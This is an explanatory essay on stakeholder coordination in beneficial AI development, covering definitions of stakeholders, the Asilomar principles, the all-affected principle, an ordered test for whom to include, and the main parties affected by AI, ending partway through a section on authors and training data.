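# Stakeholder Coordination in Beneficial AI Research and Development: Which Parties Must Be Included and Why

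## What stakeholder coordination means in AI development

Stakeholder coordination in AI research and development means identifying who affects AI systems or is affected by them, giving those parties a say in decisions, and getting them to act together where none can succeed alone. The parties include the companies that build AI models, the organisations that buy them, governments, researchers, workers, and people who never chose to use AI but live with its results. The term "stakeholder" came from management theory and passed into engineering standards. "Beneficial AI" became common through an open letter and a conference that AI researchers and their supporters organised between 2015 and 2017.

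### Who counts as a stakeholder

The word "stakeholder" first appeared in the management literature in 1963, in an internal memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute. The researchers there wanted a term wider than "stockholder", and they defined stakeholders as "those groups without whose support the organization would cease to exist". They listed shareowners, employees, customers, suppliers, lenders and society. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, traced this history and defined a stakeholder as "any group or individual who can affect or is affected ..." what an organisation sets out to achieve. Most later writers start from this definition.

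The words "is affected by" in Freeman's definition of a stakeholder include people who have little power over a company. For example, a company might sell software that sorts job applications. Employers pay for it, engineers build it, a cloud provider hosts it, and a regulator can fine the company. A manager who cares only about the company's survival will consider all of them, because they can help or hurt it. A rejected applicant can do very little to the company, which doesn't need their goodwill. The applicant did not buy the software and may not know it exists, but is still a stakeholder because it affects them. People whose lives an AI system changes, although they never chose to use it, are affected non-users.

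Freeman had a practical reason for the wider wording. He argued that groups with no effect on companies twenty years earlier could affect them by the 1980s, largely because companies had ignored what they were doing to those groups, so listing affected groups served as an early warning. Freeman (2004), in *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, explained more bluntly that he and his co-author had taken the viewpoint of senior management, and that a firm needed a strategy for any group that could affect it, or "be affected by it, and reciprocate". On that reading, the rejected applicant, who cannot reciprocate, is no longer a stakeholder. In the 1984 book, Freeman also lets managers ignore, for the time being, groups with little or no impact on the corporation, and tells them to count terrorists as stakeholders if terrorists can disrupt the business. His concern was leverage over the firm, so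 anyone who uses his definition to argue that AI companies owe a hearing to the people they affect needs a further argument, which he did not set out to supply.

Engineers define stakeholders in relation to a system rather than a company, which fits AI somewhat better. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — System life cycle processes* (2023), an international standard, defines a stakeholder as a person or organisation with a "right, share, claim, or interest" in the system itself, or in whether it has the qualities they need. The words "right" and "claim" cover entitlements, which "affect" does not. For example, a patient may have a legal right over medical records that a hospital wants to use for training, whether or not the patient has any influence over the hospital. The standard's examples include people whom a system influences for good or ill. SEBoK's *Stakeholder (glossary)*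 (2025) reproduces an earlier, open-ended list from a related 2010 draft standard, which ranged from end users to regulators but named nobody who was merely affected. The 2023 standard also notes that stakeholders' interests may conflict with each other or with the system, so a person who wants the system never to be built can still be a stakeholder in it.

The widest definition of a stakeholder is in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international vocabulary for AI. It also includes anyone who can "perceive itself to be affected", as quoted by Holistic AI, an AI governance company. For a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, that is close to everybody. A workable definition for AI, drawing on each source, is a person, group or organisation that affects an AI system or decision, is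 affected by it, or has a recognised claim on it. This definition gives an organiser a list of candidates but does not settle which of them the organiser must include.

### What "beneficial AI" came to mean

On January 11, 2015, leading researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). Technology entrepreneurs and academics had founded the non-profit institute the year before. The letter followed a private conference of AI leaders and researchers from other disciplines, which *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) described soon afterwards.

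The open letter argued that AI research had until then concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". Since those techniques were becoming valuable products, researchers should also work on making them good for society. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do", the signatories wrote. They called for economists, lawyers and philosophers to join computer scientists in the work. More than 11,000 people have signed the letter, including the founders of DeepMind, the heads of several corporate laboratories, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

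Beneficial AI, in this sense, is AI researched and built for the good of society, not for capability alone. The letter widened the range of disciplines involved. It did not address who "we" are, though as a call for research it perhaps did not need to.

Two years later the institute held a second conference, at the Asilomar conference grounds in California, and published the result as the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). There are 23 of them. Small groups of attendees criticised the drafts and sometimes wrote competing versions, and the organisers then surveyed everyone present. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute. The first says that research should aim at beneficial intelligence and not "undirected intelligence". These bear most directly on coordination:

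- Research Culture (no. 4) calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers.
- Race Avoidance (no. 5) reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."
- Shared Benefit (no. 14) holds that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and Shared Prosperity (no. 15) adds that the wealth it creates should be spread broadly.
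- Common Good (no. 23) reserves superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation.

In these principles, developers cooperate with one another, and everyone else appears mostly as a recipient of benefits. The word "stakeholders" occurs once, in principle 9, where it refers to the designers and builders of AI. Principles 12 and 17 come closest to giving outsiders a say. Principle 12 covers people's right to control the data they generate, and under principle 17, advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which a society depends.

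Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace this gap to how the principles came about. The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only" and says it holds them to improve coordination. Blue and Hogan object that such a process lets the people who develop a technology set the terms on which the public and regulators later discuss it. The 90% figure is good evidence of agreement among those invited, but not of what anyone else thought. The institute's position has since moved. Its 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban lasting until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

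### Inclusion and coordination are separate tasks

Inclusion means giving parties a say in a decision, which can range from a chance to comment to a veto. Writers on participation often picture this range as a ladder. Coordination means getting several parties, each with some power, to act together when one acting alone would fail. People often use the two words interchangeably, and an organiser who does so may achieve one and assume they have achieved both.

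Child welfare agencies in the United States use algorithmic systems to help decide where to place children and which families pose a risk. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) warn that leaving caseworkers, foster youth and foster families out of the design can lead to decisions that harm the children. Suppose one software company consults all of these groups, learns that its risk score penalises parents for having once asked for help, and holds the product back for a year to fix the fault. Meanwhile, a competitor that consulted nobody sells its own tool to the agencies. The first company included the people affected, but the two companies did not coordinate, so the children get the worse tool. Now suppose instead that all the companies agree on a common accuracy test and keep to it, but no caseworker or family helps design it. The companies have coordinated, but their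 test measures only what they thought to measure, so tools can pass it with the same fault, which a parent would have quickly pointed out.

The second outcome has a well-known precedent at the same conference grounds. In 1974 a committee of American scientists under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until biologists understood the hazards better. Blue and Hogan recount that this led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to agree on the terms for lifting it, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health adopted their containment rules as funding guidelines. Competing laboratories had stopped promising work without a law requiring it, but the public had no part in the decision.

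Berg later argued that the meeting worked because it was narrow, with participants keeping to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. This is a serious argument against inviting more people. But when many of the original organisers met again in 2000 with ethicists, historians and government officials, the group concluded that the old model no longer fitted. Views had polarised. Disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about containment did not resolve commercial and ethical objections, and the money now in genetics had weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI development today looks much more like genetics did in 2000 than in 1974.

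### Where the decisions are made

Stakeholders' input matters only while someone is still making the decision it concerns. ISO/IEC divides an AI system's life into stages, from inception through design, validation and deployment to retirement, and distinguishes the organisations that produce a system from its customers and its "subjects". For large general-purpose models, a slightly different division into stages is more useful because research and training make up so much of the work.

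| Stage | What someone has to decide | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Which problems to work on and which abilities to pursue | Company leaders and senior researchers; funding agencies for much university work |
| Data | What to collect, license or leave out, and how to label it | The developer's engineers and lawyers, and its data suppliers |
| Training | How large a model to build and which behaviour to reward | The developer's research leads, within a budget that executives set |
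| Testing | Which risks to look for and what counts as failing | The developer's own teams; outside evaluators where the developer invites them or a law requires them |
| Release | Whether to offer the model, when, and to whom | The developer's executives, sometimes its board; regulators where a law gives them power |
| Deployment | What task the system performs, on whom, and with what human check | The organisation that adopts it, such as a hospital, employer or public agency |
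| Later changes | When to update, restrict or withdraw the system | The developer for the model, the adopting organisation for its own use of it |

The developer makes most of these decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. By the time a company tests a system, it has usually spent most of the money, and it is hard to reconsider whether to build the system at all. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore want communities to help choose which problems researchers work on, starting from the problem without assuming that AI is the answer. They suggest that funders consult community partners before writing a call for proposals.

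In practice, however, AI projects often seem to involve stakeholders without giving them influence over the core objectives. This was true of most projects in a review of 80 research articles cited in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025). The paper's own survey of 130 AI practitioners, with ten follow-up interviews, found that companies involve stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons such as customer value and legal compliance. Most respondents came from an online pool of paid research participants, so the survey is better evidence that this pattern exists than of how common it is across the industry. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, since customers can take their money elsewhere.

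Deployment moves the decision to a different organisation. A patient who objects to an AI triage tool will normally have to complain to the hospital, which may know little about how the developer trained it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no organisation controls later changes, because anybody with a copy can alter the model and the developer cannot withdraw it.

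### Why good intentions are not enough

Release decisions show most clearly why stakeholders must be coordinated as well as included. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write that a responsible developer must be willing to delay a release, and to abandon a project that cannot meet a high bar of safety. Suppose several companies would all like another six months of testing. Each knows that if it waits and the others do not, it may lose customers, staff and investment to them, while the public still gets a hastily tested product. So each releases early, although all would have preferred that everyone wait, because no company can make the others wait by waiting itself. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does better by acting alone although all would gain from acting together, and it can arise even when no one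 is reckless or greedy.

The problem is worse when a product can harm people who didn't buy it. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, give the example of the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured the people in the car, but also pedestrians, who may not be customers and so can't pressure the company by taking their business elsewhere. A company that answers only to its customers will tend to spend too little on preventing that kind of harm. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues grant that in some markets later entrants do better. How strong the competitive pressure is among AI developers, and what weakens it, needs a separate analysis of their incentives.

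An organiser therefore starts by deciding which parties must be included and why, and then decides how much say each one gets and how to check that it counted. The next step is to work within a single company, where the public can help decide how a model should behave and where boards, employees and outside evaluators can act as checks. The organiser then turns to coordination between rival developers, because a company that has listened well may still be unable to act on what it heard. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. The last step is national rules and coordination between countries, for the decisions that companies cannot or will not settle on their own.

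## Reasons for including a party and tests for deciding

Nearly everyone may count as a stakeholder in a public-facing AI system, a problem that *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) also raises, so an organiser needs a reason for including each party. There are four main reasons: the party's interests may be at stake, it may know something the developer doesn't, it may be able to block the decision or have to carry it out, or it may have a legal or democratic right to be included. These reasons often support including different people. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, the law professors Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) argue that nobody can design participation well without first deciding why they want it.

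### Four reasons and whom they bring in

People whose interests are at stake should be included because the decision will change their lives, whether or not they have any influence or anything to teach the developer. Fairness requires this even when the developer already knows what they will say. It also applies to everyone in the same position, so hearing from three tenants is not enough when thousands of others are affected, unless the three can speak for them.

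If the developer wants knowledge, three tenants may be enough. When the US government's health insurance site HealthCare.gov launched in 2013, many users could not find their way around it or understand its insurance terms. Mihalcea and colleagues think that studies with a varied group of applicants could have found these faults before launch. The search for knowledge can also bring in people with no stake. *Who Should Decide* gives the example of a university department hiring an academic. Plausible answers to who should choose include members of the university and perhaps outside experts, but not the job candidates, whose lives the choice changes most.

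A party that can block a decision or has to carry it out is included for practical reasons. Nurses who distrust a diagnostic tool can ignore its output, and a data supplier can refuse to renew a licence. Freeman was mainly concerned with this kind of reason, which no longer applies once a party loses its leverage.

A right can come from law, as when a statute lets people challenge an automated decision, or from democracy. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases a general right to participate partly on democratic legitimacy. AI systems now shape access to loans and university places, so citizens should be able to deliberate on what data the systems use, what their goals are and how people get redress. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) gives examples of decisions that may need a democratic process, such as whether AI agents can be legal persons or replace human workers, but deliberately takes no position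 on which decisions need one.

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, show what goes wrong when an organiser relies on stakes alone. They imagine a tool that predicts for judges whether a convicted defendant will reoffend, and apply the definition of a stakeholder from value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology. This definition counts anyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it. It includes the owner of a for-profit prison, because a tool that overpredicts reoffending would send more people to prison, but it may exclude a legislator. Someone could reply that angry voters give the legislator a stake, so they imagine a "divine alien legislator", duly elected by the people of Earth but living light-years away, where nothing on Earth can affect it. It still seems wrong to leave this legislator out.

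They solve this by counting only parties to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner, but only because they stipulate that the system owes the owner nothing beyond basic human rights. It fits the legislator badly, since an election gives the alien authority over the tool, which is different from the tool having an obligation to the alien. The examples show that stake and authority are separate reasons for including a party. They also leave room for organisers to distinguish between asking a party for information and giving weight to its interests, as they often need to do. For example, a developer could ask the prison owner for data on what happens to prisoners after release and give no weight to the owner's profits.

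### The all-affected principle

Political theorists call the argument from interests the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains its appeal by pointing out that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed its awkward results. For example, a friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections.

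Dahl had governments in mind, but Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, extends the principle to companies, arguing that national laws no longer protect people adequately from what other organisations do, and that an employer can restrict a worker's freedom as much as a law can. In Fung's version, people should be able to influence an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply affect" their important interests. Fung limits the principle to organisations, so it does not govern individuals' intimate decisions. This is Fung's answer to a famous example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to a woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. A simpler answer is that the woman has a right to choose and the men do not, however much they care.

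*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes a more basic objection, that arguments from the principle to global democracy do not specify what is wrong with being affected. A company that loses customers to a better product is affected, but nobody has wronged it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, holds that only harms can create a claim to participate, and that the definition of harm must exclude trivial harms and "nosy" preferences about how other people live. By this standard, someone whose teenage child uses an AI companion would have a claim to influence how the company designs it, but someone who is merely upset that strangers talk to AI companions would not.

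### Who is affected before anyone has decided?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin raised a different problem in 2007. Suppose a software company is building a tool that ranks applicants for a city's subsidised flats. It has money to adapt the application form for one group, either blind applicants or those who read little English. Only the chosen group's situation will change, so nobody can say whom the decision actually affects until the company has made it, when it is too late to ask them. Lagerspetz, who sets out the problem with two similar options, thinks that both groups plainly have interests at stake and that a sound principle would include both.

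Goodin's solution is to count everyone whom the decision could affect. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) extends this to "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". The software company could have spent the same money in another city, or on something unrelated to housing, so the group that must be included keeps growing. Goodin accepts this result, and in his ideal world everyone votes on everything. He thinks the extra voters do no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

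Lagerspetz replies with an example in which a decision affects 1,000 voters but not a million others. People with nothing at stake vote on prejudice, trivial interests or mistakes rather than at random, and the outcome for the thousand then depends on those votes. Even random votes don't cancel exactly. If a million people toss coins, the gap between yes and no has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so the thousand would lose about one time in six even if they all agreed. A developer holds this kind of vote when it asks all of its users whether to keep a feature that only deaf users need.

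Another solution, from Fung, is to revise who is included as effects appear. Two neighbouring towns can govern themselves separately until one starts building power plants whose fumes drift over the border. The other town then has a claim to influence decisions about the plants. This approach suits a product that a company updates every few months, but it works badly when the first harm is severe or nobody can undo the decision, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

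For a single decision, an organiser can avoid both problems by first listing the realistic options and then including everyone whom any option could seriously harm. The housing company would include both groups of applicants but not the rest of the world. This method gives whoever writes the list a great deal of power, so the list should include "do not build it" unless somebody can explain why that option should be left out.

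Some theorists avoid the puzzle by counting those subject to the rules instead of those affected. Lagerspetz calls this the all-subjected principle, and cites the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be allowed into the legislature. Its advantage is that a government knows in advance who must obey its laws. An AI company passes no laws, but the nearest equivalent to people subject to them would be the people whom a system scores, sorts or refuses. A developer can usually list these people before launch. The list would leave out a housing officer whose job the system replaces, and the children of an applicant it rejects.

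The remaining reply concerns how much influence each person gets once included. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. In their example, there are three voters and three proposals, and each voter has a very large stake in a different proposal, larger than the other two voters' stakes in it combined.

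| Voter | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **Yes, large stake** | No, small stake | No, small stake |
| B | No, small stake | **Yes, large stake** | No, small stake |
| C | No, small stake | No, small stake | **Yes, large stake** |
| Result with equal votes | Fails, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 | Fails, 2 to 1 |
| Result weighted by stake | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With equal votes, everybody loses on the matter they care about most. Weighting votes by stake also solves much of Goodin's problem, since people with almost nothing at stake can be included without outvoting the others. One objection is that rich people own more and so have more at stake. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money is not necessarily a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to those who have little of it, though they admit that some rich people would sometimes have more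 influence. They reject other theorists' proposals to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions, or to give extra weight to people who are badly off.

In practice, it is hard to decide who should set the weights. *Democracy and Representation* makes the related point that when a voting system needs continual adjustment, the authority to adjust it has to come from somewhere other than the votes it regulates. A company that weighted its critics' stakes would be judging its own case. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a "tripwire". If a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it, something may be wrong and someone should look into it. This is probably the most useful version for a company because it doesn't require exact weights or a final list of parties to include.

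### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Management researchers have mostly asked a different question, which is whom managers actually pay attention to. The best-known answer is the salience model that Mitchell, Agle and Wood published in 1997, where salience means the priority that managers give to a party's claims. It depends on three attributes:

- Power is the ability to get the organisation to do what the party wants, through force, money or reputation.
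- Legitimacy is the general perception that the party's claim is proper.
- Urgency means that the claim is important to the party and cannot wait.

A party with only one of the three attributes (power, legitimacy and urgency) gets little attention, a party with two gets more, and a party with all three gets a great deal. Mitchell, Agle and Wood compared parties that have only urgency to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears". They called parties with legitimacy and urgency but no power "dependent", because they need somebody stronger to take up their cause. Their example was the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, where local residents had legitimate and urgent claims but little power to enforce them.

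This is a plausible description of managers but poor advice on whom to include, because it would repeat the mistakes managers already make. The attributes depend on what managers perceive, so if a company's executives have never thought about rejected job applicants, the applicants score low, and the low score then seems to justify ignoring them. Power also counts as much as legitimacy, so a large customer with a weak complaint can rank equally with a powerless group that has a good one. Urgency matters for when an organiser should hear a party, but seems irrelevant to whether to include it.

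Stakeholder analysis can easily slip from description into advice. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), which applies the method to AI supply chains, notes that it serves both as social science and as a basis for claims about how organisations should behave. The paper's test for who counts is whether the parties really affect each other and what claims they can "reasonably" make on each other, though it concedes that people dispute what is reasonable.

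Fung reports a study by Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeljken in which leaders of international charities said they ought to be accountable to donors, board members, the people their programmes served, host governments, staff and the public. They said they were actually accountable mainly to donors and boards, through audits and evaluations, and largely unaccountable to the people they served. AI companies have less reason than charities to think about people who are not their customers, so the gap between whom they think they should answer to and whom they do answer to is unlikely to be smaller.

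An organiser can still use the salience model to predict which parties colleagues will overlook. Anyone with a good claim but no power is likely to be missing from the first draft of a stakeholder list.

### Stakeholders as rights-holders

Kaminski and Malgieri object to using the word "stakeholder" for people whom AI systems harm. A typical consultation treats these people as one more interest to balance, alongside companies, trade associations and technical experts. But many of the people harmed hold human rights that the system puts at risk, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and these are a different kind of claim from a developer's wish to launch sooner. Kaminski and Malgieri would therefore call them rights-holders and give their rights priority over technical expertise. They also reject treating affected people as experts in their own lives, because that would give them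 only the same standing as the engineers.

The change of name is meant to have practical effects. Someone with a right can go to court or to a regulator, whereas someone with only a stake has to be invited to take part. Data protection laws already give individuals rights, such as the right to have a decision explained or to challenge it. Kaminski and Malgieri want groups to be able to use such rights together. If enough people challenged an AI system already in use, a regulator could require the company to reassess its risks and redesign it, and a very high number of challenges could lead to a recall. A single representative challenge could also reopen the decisions made about a whole group. They add that a low number of challenges would not prove a system harmless, since the people it hurts are often badly placed to complain.

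Their strongest model is Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves. It is based on the internationally recognised right to free, prior and informed consent, which allows a community to refuse as well as to be heard.

The argument from rights is persuasive for people with a recognised right, and it explains why a developer can't settle a discrimination complaint by pointing to a well-attended workshop. It is much weaker for people who suffer large losses without any violation of their rights. For example, a translator whose income halves because clients switch to AI may have no legal claim against anybody. Rights also differ between countries. Kaminski and Malgieri note that the US Constitution gives no individual right to privacy against private companies. A group right also needs someone to exercise it, so it must be settled who speaks for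 the group. A recognised right is therefore a good reason to include a party, but the lack of one is only a weak reason to exclude it.

### The case against wide inclusion

Inclusion takes time and money. Park (2025), head of inclusive research at the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI* that private companies are trying to beat their competitors to market and that advice which ignores this won't be followed. How widely a company consults should depend heavily on whether the decision can be reversed. A company can change the wording of a chatbot's refusals next week, so consulting widely beforehand would be wasteful. But it cannot take back published model weights, and delaying their release does little harm compared with a mistake.

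Consultation also burdens the people consulted. Park warns that some may find their time wasted when nothing they said is used, and that some projects have exploited the unpaid intellectual work of marginalised communities. Anyone who has to comment separately on every AI system will soon stop. Kaminski and Malgieri suggest having people act through representatives and collectives, and using what they say about one system to inform general policy. A disability organisation could then object once to a fault shared by many systems instead of writing to each company.

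Vetoes are a more serious problem because each additional one makes a proposal less likely to pass. If ten parties can each block a proposal, and each has an independent 90% chance of accepting it, it passes about 35% of the time. With twenty parties, it passes about 12% of the time. Good proposals fail along with bad ones, and a party that cares little about the proposal can hold out for a concession. These are reasons not to give many parties a veto, but most inclusion doesn't involve one. A party can give evidence, or force the developer to reconsider and explain itself, without being able to stop the project. Vetoes make the most sense for parties with a right to refuse.

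Even when no party has a veto, including many parties produces conflicting advice. Park calls choosing between stakeholders "extremely difficult" because some must eventually take priority. No procedure removes that difficulty, but an organiser who knows why each party was included has some basis for choosing.

Another objection is that most people don't understand the technology. *Democracy and Representation* even doubts that people have settled preferences about most of what affects them, since they lack the information, analytical skill and imagination to form them. This is true of many technical questions, and few tenants could say whether a ranking model is statistically well calibrated. But whether an old debt should count against someone who needs a home is not a technical question, and engineers have no special skill in answering it. Berg's case for a narrow meeting at Asilomar holds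 only if the disagreement is technical. Kaminski and Malgieri add that people who are always excluded never get the chance to learn.

Companies also object on grounds of secrecy, because outsiders cannot judge a system without information that may be valuable to competitors. Kaminski and Malgieri call worries about trade secrets "largely overblown" and suggest that regulators could pass on test results, such as error rates for different groups of people, which reveal little about how a system works. They are probably right about housing or hiring software. The objection is much stronger for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because publishing the details the public needs to judge the risk would create that risk. In that case, a developer can publish the decision it faces and the level of risk it would accept, and show the details only to a few vetted outsiders.

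Some of these objections justify including fewer parties or giving them less say, but none justifies choosing parties because they are the easiest to reach or the hardest to ignore.

### An ordered test

The reasons for including a party can serve as a series of questions, asked in order. Rights come before stakes because, as in Nozick's example, a large stake in a decision doesn't override someone else's right to make it. Power comes last because powerful parties rarely need help getting noticed.

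1. What is the decision, and which options are really open? Include doing nothing.
2. Who has a legal right in the decision, or democratic authority over it? They come in, and consulting other people does not replace them.
3. Whom could any of the options harm deeply or repeatedly? They come in however little power they have. If they cannot speak for themselves, as with young children or future generations, they need what Goodin calls a guardian, someone who both knows their interests and will act on them.
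4. What does the organiser not know, and who does? Invite enough of these people to find out, whether or not they have a stake.
5. Who can block the decision, and who has to carry it out? Discuss with them what is workable, but give their wishes no extra weight because of their power.

Anyone who does not come in under questions 2 to 5 can send comments.

Suppose the housing company must now decide whether its ranking should count past rent arrears against an applicant. It is considering which of three parties to include: applicants with old debts, the city housing officers who will use the ranking, and the private landlords who supply half of the flats. Their order of priority depends on which of the four reasons the company applies.

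| Reason | Applicants with old debts | Housing officers | Landlords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | First: local law lets them challenge a refusal | Second: their union must get notice of new tools | Third: their contracts cover rent, not the choice of tenant |
| Stake | First: they could lose the chance of a home | Third: they would handle more appeals | Second: they could lose some rent |
| Knowledge | Second: they know how the debts arose | First: they know which records are wrong and which debtors later pay | Third: they know only their own tenants |
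| Power | Third: they can complain one at a time | Second: they can disregard the ranking | First: they can withdraw their flats |

Under the ordered test, the applicants are included at questions 2 and 3 because they have a right to challenge the result and the most to lose from it. The officers are also included, mainly for what they know about the records. The landlords are included at question 5, whereas a manager who went by power would call them first and might never reach the applicants. The landlords' threat to withdraw flats is a real constraint, but it doesn't entitle them to decide who gets a home. The company could ask the city to guarantee unpaid rent, which would meet their concern without pushing anyone down the list.

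The test also identifies two parties that the company had not considered. Applicants without debts should be included under question 3 because they would wait longer if the ranking ignored arrears. The elected city council should be included because it has authority over who gets subsidised housing, even though, like the alien legislator, it may have nothing to lose either way. Before writing the code, the company should ask the council whether an old debt should keep someone from getting a home, since that decision belongs to the council.

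## The parties with a stake in AI development

Most decisions about AI affect the same kinds of party, so an organiser can start from a standard list and remove those that a particular decision doesn't affect. Organisers who start without a list tend to invite whoever is closest. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines 37 AI projects that had involved outsiders. Most had recruited either the system's future users or the people who labelled its data. Kim and colleagues chose the projects to show a range of methods, so the pattern may not hold for the whole field. But they also cite an interview study in which 70% of practitioners said the groups they had consulted were not inclusive.

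### Companies that build, supply and deploy AI

Developers and their investors stand to gain or lose the most money. Developers make most of the decisions, from research agenda to release, and only they know how they trained a model, what it did in internal tests and what they plan to build next. Investors have power because developers repeatedly need more money from them. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave its largest investor, Microsoft, almost no notice. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to join him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, even though the board had the formal right to dismiss him.

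Chip and cloud suppliers sell to many developers at once, so they gain if AI grows and depend little on the success of any one model. They know who is buying how much computing power and what the next generation of chips will be able to do, and they can ration supply. They are hard to ignore, so clear cases of leaving them out are hard to find. The closest is probably a US rule that failed to anticipate how they would respond. In October 2022 the government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the rate at which chips exchange data. Within weeks Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, was offering a version with a slower data rate, and the government took about a year to close the loophole. Nvidia's engineers could easily have predicted this, but they had strong reasons not to volunteer it.

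A hospital, bank or city council that deploys an AI system is accountable for how the system affects people. Its staff know who will read the output, what happens when the output is wrong and what data they will still be collecting next year. They can also refuse to use the system. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, and three said that tools they had built for non-profit partners were no longer in use. In some cases the partner had changed how it collected data, which made the tool obsolete. In another project the partner's chief executive was enthusiastic at first, but the collaboration broke down just before deployment. The researcher thought afterwards that the partner should have attended many more meetings, including the technical ones. Five interviews are too few to show how common such failures are.

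### Users and people who never chose the system

Users have a stake in whether a system is useful, safe and private. They know what they use it for, which developers often guess wrongly. A single user has almost no power, but a company quickly notices when many leave. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many people had built their work around GPT-4o, and some had become attached to it. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Free users did not get it back, so the power in this case lay mostly with paying customers.

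People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it often have more at stake than its users. A false alarm from a fraud detection tool might take up a few minutes of a clerk's time but leave the flagged family without an income. Only the family knows whether the alarm was false and what harm it did. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Over several years, officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud, though not every case began with the model. Parents who asked why they were being pursued often could not find out. They could have told the authority that it was making mistakes, but they had no way to make it listen. The scandal led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

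Some organisers deliberately leave out people who are affected by a tool but don't use it themselves. Kim and colleagues describe a project to build a tool for healthcare workers that did not recruit patients, because they were harder to engage and had a less direct relationship to the tool. This reasoning is common, but it gets the priorities wrong, because the patient's relationship to the tool is indirect only in that someone else uses it.

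### Workers

AI affects the workers who build it, those who prepare its data and those whose jobs it changes. Developers' employees know the most and can resign or speak out, so they may act as a check on the company. Data workers, who label examples and rate answers, know which instructions made no sense and what kinds of material went into training, but they have little power because a contractor can usually replace them. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI had taken home about $2 an hour or less. Data workers are also among the groups that projects recruit most often, but Kim and colleagues note that critics regard much of this crowdsourced participation as labour that gives people little influence over the system.

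Workers whose jobs AI changes know parts of the job that an outsider would miss. Their power depends largely on whether they have a union. In 2023, American film and television writers asked the studios for limits on AI, and the studios offered annual meetings to discuss technology. The writers struck for 148 days, partly over limits on AI. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating AI output as a writer's work. Translators and illustrators had a similar stake, but they mostly work freelance and had no one to strike with.

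### Authors and other contributors of data

Developers train models on books, articles, code and forum posts that other people wrote. The writers have a stake in whether they are paid and whether a model competes with them, and their main power is to sue. They also know who owns the text, which is often unclear to outsiders.

Three authors, led by the thriller novelist Andrea Bartz, sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024. The judge, William Alsup, found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. By then authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*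 (2026).

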